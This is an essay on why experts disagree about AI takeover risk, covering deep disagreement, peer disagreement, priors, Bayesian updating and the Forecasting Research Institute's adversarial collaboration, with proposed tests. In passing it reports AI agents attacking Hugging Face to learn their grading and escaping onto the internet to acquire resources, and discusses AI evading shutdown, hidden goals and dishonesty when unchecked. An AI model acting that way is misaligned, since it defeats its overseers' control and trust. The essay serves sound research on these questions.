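### Standards that support themselves

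Arguing about what counts as good evidence is harder. Suppose someone doubts that your eyesight is reliable. You could look again or read a measuring instrument, but either way you would be using your eyes. An argument is epistemically circular if it relies on a source of beliefs to show that the same source is reliable. Lynch (2009), in *Epistemic circularity and epistemic disagreement*, allows that you might still know things by sight without first proving that sight is reliable. But this won't help you in an open dispute with someone who trusts a different source, because a circular argument gives them no reason that they can recognise as one.

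Lynch, as quoted by Melchior, sets four conditions for a deep disagreement. The two people share a goal, such as forming true beliefs. They trust different methods, which can lead to incompatible conclusions. They have no further principle in common that would settle which method is better, and each can defend their own method only with a circular argument.

In the alignment dispute, someone who holds the empirical view might say that long arguments about AI deserve little trust because their predictions have often failed. A pessimist might say that tests on weak systems deserve little trust because a system that could defeat people would be in a different situation from one that couldn't. The first person appeals to experience to defend relying on experience, and the second appeals to theory to defend relying on theory. If each accepts only their own kind of support, neither can give the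 other a reason to change.

Each side uses both empirical evidence and conceptual arguments. Yudkowsky and Soares defend their distrust of tests partly with historical examples, and Amodei criticizes conceptual arguments but also makes one. Christiano challenged Yudkowsky to make competing forecasts because he assumed they would both accept the results as a test of judgment. People who share this much usually have some further principle to appeal to, so most of the dispute doesn't meet Lynch's third condition.

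The condition comes closest to being met for the first AI able to take control. Someone who has predicted the behavior of weaker systems very well deserves trust about this one only if that record carries over to it, and the disagreement is about whether it does.

A circular defence has some value, because some standards fail their own tests. Someone who says that only experiments can tell us about superhuman AI has no experiment on superhuman AI to support that claim. A pessimist who trusts arguments with many steps should be equally willing to trust one that ends in optimism. Even if two standards both passed such tests, it wouldn't follow that each was right for the people who held it. Carter (2016) argues that circularity seriously threatens our attempts to justify basic principles, but that it supports this kind of relativism no more than it supports scepticism or simply holding firm.

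### Whether to meet in the middle

If Miriam and Tom are equally intelligent and have read the same papers, perhaps each should move towards the other's view. Elga (2007) defends this for simple cases in *Reflection and Disagreement*. For example, you and a friend watch a horse race, and you think horse A won while she thinks horse B did. On Elga's view, if you have always considered her as good a judge as you are, you should become less confident that A won.

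If you could reasonably be 70% confident that you were right whenever you and your friend disagreed, then after 100 disagreements you would expect to have been right about 70 times. You would conclude that you were the better judge without learning the result of any race. Elga finds this absurd, and concludes that you should think you and your friend are equally likely to be right.

He calls this the equal weight view, but it doesn't always require equal weight. You should trust your friend as much as you would have before thinking about the question, if you had known then what you now know about the circumstances. If you are dividing the bill for a modest dinner and you get $28 while your friend gets $280, you can keep your answer, because you would have expected anyone who gave such an absurd figure to be wrong.

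The view seems to imply that people should suspend judgment on almost everything controversial. Elga denies this, using the example of Ann and Beth, friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about abortion. Ann should give Beth's opinion equal weight only if, leaving aside her own reasoning about abortion, she would expect Beth to be as likely as she is to be right. But they have also discussed whether people have souls and whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of these questions too.

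Ann could try to set aside all the related questions, but then she would have almost nothing to judge Beth by. She may know that Beth is good at mathematics, but whether that makes someone good at ethics depends on the ethical views Ann has set aside. Elga compares this to asking whether Jennifer Lopez dated Ben Affleck while setting aside your belief that the Earth exists. Neither question has an answer, so Ann can't use the equal weight view to decide what to do.

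Opinions about alignment also come in clusters. Miriam thinks that very capable systems will be general planners, that evolution is a useful guide to training and that good behaviour in tests shows little. Tom disagrees with all of this. If she leaves aside only the question of takeover when she assesses his judgment, his other answers will make him look unreliable to her. If she leaves aside the whole cluster, she has to decide whether to judge him by the models he has built, his record of forecasting elections or his years of thinking about superintelligence. People disagree about which of these makes someone a good judge of AI risk, just as the two groups in the adversarial collaboration looked to different experts.

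So the equal weight view may not require Miriam to change her view. But Elga says that people who share most of their outlook should give each other's opinions significant weight, and that his view requires much more deference than most people show. Leike and Hubinger agree about most of the evidence, so each should be less confident because the other disagrees.

The adversarial collaboration falls somewhere between these cases. The two groups largely agreed about how capable AI would be by 2100 and about the chance of an early solution to alignment, so each had some reason to think the other was sensible. Yet the sceptics barely changed their estimate. If a single person had gone from 0.10% to 0.12% after hearing the concerned group's 25%, they would have given that figure a weight of less than 0.1% in a simple average, or about 3% in a geometric average of odds. Such a small weight is hard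 to justify unless they had good grounds for thinking the concerned group far less reliable.

Standing firm also has a drawback. Seminar's *Persistent disagreement* points out that if you can easily dismiss the opinion of an equally expert colleague, their disagreement gives you no reason to re-examine your own view or look for better methods.

### Where priors come from

Miriam and Tom may say that they simply have different priors, but Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, thinks such a difference needs a defence. In his example, two astronomers have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is infinite, and each has to explain why their own prior is more likely to be accurate than the other's.

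Suppose a coin toss had given Miriam her 75% prior for an AI takeover and Tom his 5%, and the other result would have swapped them. The coin has nothing to do with AI, so learning how it landed shouldn't change the probability Miriam gave a takeover before the toss. But if she trusts whichever prior she receives, her probability will be 75% after one result and 5% after the other. She can't consistently believe that a coin chose her prior and also that she should keep it.

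Hanson calls his condition pre-rationality. It says that your prior should match what you would believe if you started with no prior, had only a view about how people come to have the priors they do, and then learned which ones everyone received:

q(takeover | everyone's actual priors) = your prior for takeover

To keep her 75%, Miriam must believe that whatever gave her this prior would have given her a lower one if takeover were less likely. She must also believe that Tom's prior doesn't depend on how likely takeover is, except to the extent that it follows hers. Hanson thinks ordinary accounts of where attitudes come from don't support such beliefs. If optimism is partly genetic, for example, one sibling inherits more of it than another by chance, not because optimism is more accurate for that sibling.

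Perhaps Miriam came to the subject through friends who worried about AI, and Tom through a laboratory that had been through several waves of hype. If they would have held each other's views had their careers been swapped, they need to say which background was the better guide. Tom might answer that building AI systems taught him how they fail. But he can share that information with Miriam, and Hanson's argument then applies to any disagreement that remains.

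In *Reunderstanding Robin Hanson's Prerationality*, a critic says that his beliefs would have been much less rational if he had been born in the Dark Ages. He thinks this other version of himself would have been mistaken, which gives him no reason to doubt his current beliefs. Hanson replied that he was mainly disputing the claim that people who aren't crazy, and who know this about each other, can reasonably have different priors. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* calls the argument interesting but "not clearly right".

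Even if Hanson is right, Miriam and Tom don't have to agree, because they can disagree about the origins of their priors. But they can't end the discussion by saying "that's just my prior". They have to defend a claim about which careers and communities give people accurate expectations about AI, and others can check parts of that claim against past forecasts.

### Loyalty and self-interest

People may believe what suits their friends and employers, in which case frameworks have little to do with the dispute. Someone who works for an AI company may find it uncomfortable to think that its product could kill everyone, and someone whose friends and funders all worry about AI may find it just as uncomfortable to stop worrying.

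Fogelin's pig-headed person would accept the same reasons if less were at stake. Researchers could test for this by giving people who reject long arguments about AI a six-step argument about something unrelated, such as why a dam might fail. If they reject that argument too, they are probably applying a real standard of evidence. If they accept it and can't say what is different about AI, their standard looks like an excuse. The Forecasting Research Institute took a step toward such a test by asking whether its two groups would also divide over other topics.

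Job changes could provide another test. If a researcher moves from a company to an independent institute and changes their mind without learning anything new about AI, loyalty or self-interest is a more likely explanation than their framework, which shouldn't depend on their employer. Researchers could also compare what people say in public with the forecasts they make anonymously when they can win money for accuracy.

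Without such tests, the best evidence is what people have conceded in public. Narayanan and Kapoor, Leike and Hubinger have all revised earlier views, which they would have had little reason to do if they only wanted to protect their side. But none of them changed sides, and a person can concede details to defend a main conclusion.

Both explanations could be true of the same person. Tom may have picked up his standard of evidence from colleagues he liked, and may now apply it honestly to every subject. In that case he isn't being stubborn, but he still has to answer Hanson's question of whether those colleagues were a good guide.

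### How deep the dispute goes

Fogelin thought that deep disagreements persist after people have answered the normal criticisms, and that facts can't settle them. For example, two people can agree about when a fetus first has a heartbeat and brain waves and still disagree about abortion. The alignment dispute generally isn't like this. Leike, for instance, became more optimistic because of test results.

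Many of the disputes are what *Rationally Maintaining a Worldview* (Ranalli, 2020) calls "local", meaning that they don't depend on people's different fundamental principles. Even a disagreement about the fate of the universe can be local. The dispute over whether inoculation prompting removes bad behaviour or only hides it is local because optimists and pessimists can run the same experiment and accept the result.

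Both sides also accept probability theory, controlled experiments and many facts about how developers train models. Neither is like the people Wittgenstein imagined, who consult an oracle instead of a physicist. Optimists accuse pessimists of making claims that nothing could refute, and pessimists accuse optimists of ignoring how a test differs from the real situation. Fogelin himself held that such criticisms make sense only between people who share much common ground.

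His description better fits two other disagreements. One is about how much tests on weaker systems reveal about the first system able to take control. The other is about whether to expect disaster or safety when nobody can demonstrate either. In both, people have answered each other's criticisms for years, and their views depend on many other beliefs about minds, technology and history. Even so, they can state their disagreement in terms both sides understand, such as how likely a misaligned model is to pass a test.

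Feldman's advice is most useful for these two questions. Neither Miriam's 75% nor Tom's 5% follows from anything they both accept, so both have reason to be less confident. Their government would still have to decide whether to let a company build the system, and Feldman agrees that governments have to adopt policies even when the evidence supports no answer.

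## What evidence could still move the dispute

A government that has to act now may be able to collect better evidence before its next decision. How much that evidence narrows the disagreement depends on people's starting estimates. At the end of the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the median concerned participant put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%. Those are odds of 1 to 4 and about 1 to 832, which differ by a factor of about 208.

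Suppose the concerned participant and the sceptic agree that a new result is ten times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Each then multiplies their odds of catastrophe by ten. The concerned participant goes to about 71% and the sceptic to about 1.2%, so the gap between them grows from 20 percentage points to 70, even though they read the result in the same way.

| Combined likelihood ratio | Concerned | Sceptic | Gap in percentage points |
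| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/10 | 2.4% | 0.012% | 2.4 |
| 1 (no evidence) | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 |
| 10 | 71% | 1.2% | 70 |
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 55% | 45 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 99.2% | 0.8 |

The two people's odds differ by a factor of 208 in every row, because multiplying both odds by the same number doesn't change their ratio. Their percentages converge only when the evidence pushes both close to 0% or 100%. Reassuring evidence does this quickly because the sceptic is already near 0%, but alarming evidence has to be overwhelming to bring the sceptic close to 100%.

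Two people can agree about what to do even as their percentage estimates of the risk move apart. One sceptic in the collaboration told Rosenberg and colleagues that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". If a government would step in at 1%, a single result with a likelihood ratio of ten would put both people's estimates above that threshold.

### When people read a result differently

These calculations assume that the two people agree about the likelihood ratio, and often they don't. Alex Lawsen, an early reader of the study, suggested that this is partly because people may picture different events. Asked what they would think if they learned that an AI had resisted being shut down, a worried person may picture a system fighting off a powerful government, while an unworried person may picture something trivial that only technically counts as resistance.

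Suppose the worried person thinks such a report has a 60% chance of appearing if a catastrophe is coming and a 10% chance otherwise. Their likelihood ratio is 6, so the report would raise their probability of catastrophe from 20% to 60%. The unworried person expects some trivial case to turn up anyway, and puts the chance of a report at 90% if a catastrophe is coming and 80% if not. Their ratio is about 1.1, so their probability would stay near 0.13%. Part of this difference would disappear if the report arrived and both could see what the AI had done.

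Rosenberg and colleagues asked the concerned participants how their views would change if evaluators found that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown, and they disagreed even about the direction of the change. A participant with the alias Xander would have added ten percentage points to their risk estimate, because dangerous AI would be arriving sooner. Zoe would have worried a bit less, because it would be a good sign that evaluations could detect these abilities. Riley didn't know what the net effect would be.

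People are also poor at predicting how they would react to new evidence. Participants in the study considered a scenario in which AI caused two disasters before 2030, the second worse than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said this would raise their estimate of catastrophe to 37%. After about an hour's thought, the concerned group's median fell to 17%, below its original level.

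### Whether more data must bring agreement

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962) that enough data can largely overcome differences in people's priors. If two people see the same endless stream of observations, and neither rules out anything the other thinks possible, their predictions about the rest of the stream will almost certainly become nearly identical.

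The theorem gives no estimate of how long this takes. That matters for alignment because people may have only a limited number of observations before the first AI able to take control exists. The theorem also guarantees agreement only about what will appear in the stream.

Suppose a coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, and Ana and Ben think the two are equally likely. They can't see the coin, but a machine reports the result of each toss. Ana is 90% sure that the machine is wired correctly, while Ben is 90% sure that it is wired backwards and reports heads as tails and tails as heads.

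After a million tosses, the machine has announced heads 80% of the time. Ana is now 90% sure that the coin favours heads, and Ben is 90% sure that it favours tails. They agree almost perfectly about what the machine will announce next, but they are 80 percentage points apart about the coin, even though they agreed about it before they had any data.

*Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) studies this problem in general. It shows that even a tiny amount of uncertainty about how to interpret signals can leave people with very different beliefs after unlimited data, and it works out conditions under which this happens.

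An optimist and a pessimist about alignment may both correctly predict that the next model will pass 98% of its safety tests. If they disagree about whether a dangerous model would pass too, more tests of the same kind won't help. They need to examine how the model works internally.

Robert Aumann proved a related theorem about people who exchange opinions rather than data. Rational people with identical priors can't disagree if they have common knowledge of each other's final probabilities, meaning that each knows the other's number, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes this result and notes that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice. Participants in the collaboration knew one another's forecasts, but nobody has shown that they ever shared a prior, so the theorem doesn't imply that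 either group was irrational.

### What an answer is worth

Researchers can decide which questions are worth answering by considering each question's value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to change their opinion. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine Alice, who thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If AI does this, she will raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%.

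0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% ≈ 20%

A person's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she expects her estimate to rise on average, she should already have raised it. By the same rule, a sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance that it will ever go above 1%.

The researchers compared each question's value with that of an oracle that would reveal whether the catastrophe happens. Alice's question is worth about 2% of the oracle, which would put it among the concerned group's best. The median value of participants' personal favourite questions was about 5% of the oracle for the concerned group and 10% for the sceptics.

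Rosenberg and colleagues also estimated how much each answer would narrow a disagreement, since a question can be valuable to two people without bringing them together. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that leading models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild".

Take two participants with the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, started at 0.2%, and Yael, who was concerned, at 22.9%. A yes would take Blake to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, which widens the gap to about 30 points. A no would leave Blake at 0.196% and take Yael down to 19.4%, which narrows it to about 19. The researchers combined the pair's own forecasts into a 22% chance of a yes. They report that the expected gap falls from 22.7 points to 21.48, or by about 5%. (A direct average of the rounded figures gives about 21.7, so the exact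 number depends on the method.)

The question narrows the gap mainly because a "no" would reassure Yael. The 5% is also more substantial than it looks because, as the Forecasting Research Institute points out, if one question could be expected to remove most of a disagreement, the two sides would already disagree less.

A single probability also doesn't show how much someone could still learn. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, gives the example of a six-sided die. If you have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank, you might put the chance of rolling a star at one in three. Someone who has seen all six faces and counted two stars would say the same. If you were both then shown a fourth face with a star on it, you might raise your estimate to one in two, while the other person would learn nothing.

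Lohn wants experts to divide their opinion into certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. Two experts could both give a 25% chance of catastrophe, one by dividing their opinion into 25%, 75% and 0%, and the other by dividing it into 0.1%, 0.3% and 99.6%. The second expert has much more reason to want research, but a government that asks only for a probability can't tell the two apart.

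### What would move each side

The two groups wanted answers to different questions. The table shows the median forecasts of catastrophe that Rosenberg and colleagues collected or calculated for each answer. The median in each column can come from a different person, so a group's two medians may not average to its starting forecast.

| If this happens by 2030 | Sceptics: yes | Sceptics: no | Concerned: yes | Concerned: no |
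| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluators find AI can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 1.00% | 0.10% | 25.00% | 22.78% |
| AI sways a democratic election on its own initiative | 1.00% | 0.10% | 20.00% | 20.90% |
| Top forecasters expect a technology able to cause extinction by 2100 | 0.75% | 0.19% | 25.00% | 25.00% |
| A developer tries to disable a costly AI after it seeks power | 0.20% | 0.12% | 30.00% | 17.78% |
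| Researchers build a capable language model that can never describe violence | 0.10% | 0.10% | 8.00% | 23.75% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 0.10% | 0.10% | 25.00% | 25.00% |

Sceptics would respond to demonstrations of power and to new ways of killing people, which fits their view that killing everyone is hard. The concerned group already assumes that AI will become dangerous, so more proof of danger would do little to change their minds, but they would respond to signs that someone understands how AI works. Several said they cared about the question on a language model that never describes violence because it required a robust theoretical explanation as well as good test results.

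Economic growth, which people often discuss as a sign of dangerous AI, would not have changed either median. Many participants saw no clear link between growth and the risk, and they didn't find 4% growth very surprising.

The question about replication and shutdown stays open until the end of 2030 unless an evaluator answers yes sooner. METR has since tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, which examined what harm AI agents could do inside a company, why they might try and whether they would have the chance. The report partly overlaps with the question, but a yes requires an evaluator to conclude that models can do all three things named in the question outside the laboratory.

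Yudkowsky and his colleagues say that the OpenAI agents that got onto the internet in 2026 tried to acquire resources there, which bears on the second condition. But escaping temporarily may not count as evading deactivation, and someone would have to specify how long an escape must last. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought one of the detailed criteria was much harder to meet than the others, because leading models need specialised hardware and meeting it would take a team of human engineers.

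In 2023, the median sceptic gave a yes only a 1% chance. If the answer is yes, the median sceptic expects to raise their risk estimate to 1%, which would still be a big change by the sceptics' own standard, while the median concerned participant expects to stay at 25%.

### Predictions that people have already tested

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky managed to find a near-term question on which their forecasts differed. They disagreed about how likely it was that, by 2025, an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano recorded his own forecast as less than 8% and Yudkowsky's as more than 16%. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal scores.

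Yudkowsky had given the outcome at least twice the probability Christiano had, so the likelihood ratio in his favour is at least 2. If you had thought the two equally good judges of AI progress, you should now lean towards Yudkowsky by at least 2 to 1. Had the AIs failed, the ratio in Christiano's favour would have been only about 92 to 84, or 1.1. This is a small success for Yudkowsky, and it concerned how fast AI would improve at mathematics, so someone could expect rapid progress and still think alignment will be easy.

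Other forecasters did worse. In the 2022 tournament that preceded the collaboration, superforecasters expected the first gold medal in 2035 and experts in 2030, according to Rosenberg and colleagues. A September 2025 review found that both groups had badly underestimated near-term progress. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that later occurred.

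Most of the sceptics were superforecasters from that tournament, so the review may give them reason to be more worried. If one of them had expected powerful AI in 2090 and now expects it in 2040, there are 60 years before 2100 in which something could go wrong, instead of ten. At the same risk per year, their estimate would rise from 0.12% to about 0.7%, still far below 20%. The review is better evidence about timing than about what AI will do once it arrives, and the experts' forecasts were also too slow.

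In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a forecast of the next five years. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say he was mostly wrong about the direction of AI's social effects, which he conceded. Pessimists can cite his technical accuracy, while Narayanan and Kapoor can cite his errors to support their view that social effects are harder to predict than technology.

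Their own predictions about forecasting and persuasion are harder to score, because the guide sets no date, margin or judge. The persuasion prediction also covers only attempts to make people act against their own self-interest. A chatbot could change more people's political opinions than a trained campaigner does without making anyone act against their interests. If it got people to give more to charity, the two sides could argue about whether giving is against a person's interests.

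The collaboration had a more precise version of the forecasting question, in which an AI and a team of ten superforecasters would answer the same 100 questions. Half would be on topics with a long history of data, such as oil prices, and half on topics without one, such as a mayoral race in a small town. The AI would win if it was more accurate than the team's median forecast. In 2023 the sceptics gave this a 19% chance of happening by 2030, and the concerned group gave it 33%. The test would have a clear winner, but it might not satisfy Narayanan and Kapoor unless the human team had good tools.

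### One attack, two readings

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to find out how they were being graded. The attack is the closest thing so far to a real event that both sides had to explain. Yudkowsky and Soares blame what training teaches AI, while Narayanan and Kapoor blame OpenAI's failure to use known controls.

Both readings can be right because they answer different questions. Suppose you had thought that an attack like this had a 10% chance of happening in a given year if leading companies take basic precautions, and a 50% chance if they often don't. The attack should then multiply the odds you give to companies often skipping them by five. The incident did change Narayanan and Kapoor's minds about whether companies take these precautions.

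It is much weaker evidence about whether controls work when companies use them, which the two sides still dispute. If OpenAI hadn't used them, both sides would have expected trouble, so seeing trouble barely favors either view.

Pessimists and optimists can also interpret the agents' motive differently. A pessimist can say that the agents had no desire for power but attacked other companies because it helped with a modest goal. Soares's argument predicts this. An optimist can reply that the goal was narrow, and that the agents would have had no reason to break in if they had already known how they were being graded.

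Researchers could test this in a sealed copy of the environment, with fake companies to attack. At the start, they would fully explain the grading to half the agents. The optimist's reading would look better if those agents stayed inside, and the pessimist's would look better if they found other reasons to get out.

The attack also shows that even a carefully worded question can be ambiguous. The collaboration's question about a developer disabling an AI lists hacking as one kind of power-seeking. But it also requires an attempt to disable or destroy the system, and it is unclear whether stopping one run of a model counts. If the question resolves yes, the forecasts from 2023 imply that the median concerned participant should be at 30% and the median sceptic at 0.2%, further apart than when they started.

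### What a useful test needs

Almost anyone can explain an attack after it happens, so both sides should write down their predictions first. Researchers who study consciousness have tried this, and *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* describes two difficulties they met. Some theories predict the result of a given experiment only with extra assumptions, so their supporters have little confidence in the prediction. And if researchers look for an experiment about which every theory makes a prediction, they may end up testing a side issue.

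AI researchers could easily choose a test on which both sides expect the same result. Scores on a programming benchmark are easy to forecast, for example, but *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* mostly predict the same ones. Each side should therefore record how confident it is in its predictions and how far each possible result would change its view of the main question. If no result would change either side's view, the experiment isn't worth running to help settle the dispute.

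The two sides also need a judge they both trust. For the collaboration's question about whether someone had solved alignment, a panel chosen by the concerned group would have decided the answer, and a yes wouldn't have changed the median sceptic's view at all. For a question about regulation, Rosenberg and colleagues instead proposed a panel of forecasters, half recommended by each side. That is a better model for any result that could be interpreted in two ways.

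Pessimists can dismiss a reassuring result if the model was too weak to be dangerous, and optimists can dismiss a frightening one if nobody had tried to secure the model. Results would be harder to dismiss if both sides said in advance what capability level and safeguards would make them count. Researchers could then repeat the test on each new model as it approaches that level. They can't extend the tests to an AI that is able to take control, but they can reduce how far they have to extrapolate to one.

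In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor describe plans to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into a warning system that shows when agents become capable of transforming some area of work. They say their claims about slow adoption would face a much harder test once agents reached that point. An equivalent for alignment would track whether agents can defeat specific controls.

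Behaviour alone may leave people in Ana and Ben's position, so researchers also need evidence from inside the model. They can check how good that evidence is with a blind test. One team trains twenty models and gives ten of them a hidden goal. A second team tries to identify those ten by examining the models' internal workings. It might identify nine correctly and wrongly pick one of the others.

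If the method worked equally well on a new model, a safe model would be nine times as likely to produce a clean result as one with a hidden goal. If Miriam thought there was a 75% chance that the new model had such a goal, a clean result should lower her estimate to 25%. Tom's estimate should fall from 5% to about 0.6%. Miriam could object that planted goals may be easier to find than goals that arise by themselves, and the second team would have to answer her.

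Even a good test may not change anyone's mind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects, which asked whether they or their opponents had changed their minds. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned when their own intuition held and when their opponent's did. Learning this would also be useful in the alignment dispute, where each side tends to describe the other as simply wrong.

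### A test for each source of disagreement

Researchers could test priors by asking people on both sides to estimate the probability that each of 200 unprecedented events will happen within two years, in fields such as medicine, engineering and finance. Suppose 5% of the events do happen. If people who fear AI gave an average estimate of 20%, they probably expect too many breaks with the past and should be less sure about AI. If sceptics gave an average of 1%, they probably expect too few. An AI takeover would be much stranger than anything on the list, so the results would be evidence about people's habits of judgment, not about AI itself.

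Those who compare AI to a species and those who compare it to a technology disagree partly about what determines who stays in control. Researchers could test this by having AI agents try to break out of a realistic company network while people and weaker AI systems defend it. The defenders would keep what they learned from each round, as aviation engineers did. The researchers would then widen the capability gap between attackers and defenders. If the species comparison is better, the defenders should start to lose badly as the gap grows, however much they have learned. If the technology comparison is better, limits on access and lessons from earlier rounds should keep most attacks from succeeding.

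For theory against experiment, the obvious test is a forecasting contest. One team would predict the results of fifty unpublished alignment experiments from general arguments about goals and training. Another would extrapolate from results on earlier models. A judge would give each forecast a penalty equal to the square of its error:

penalty = (probability given − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't

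Under squared-error scoring, someone who gave 80% to a result that happened would lose 0.04 points, and someone who gave it 30% would lose 0.49. The contest should include experiments on models more capable than any the second team has data for, because pessimists think extrapolation fails there.

Finally, researchers could test how training generalizes by rewarding a model for honesty only on questions that people can check. They would then ask it questions that seem impossible to check but whose answers they secretly know. An optimist might predict that the model will be honest at least 95% as often on the second kind, and that this figure will hold or rise in more capable models. A pessimist might predict that the figure will fall. The researchers should also look for an internal signal that represents whether anyone can check the model's answer, and test how changing it affects the model's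 honesty. If the model stays honest even when the signal is set to "nobody can check", a pessimist who had predicted otherwise should become less pessimistic.
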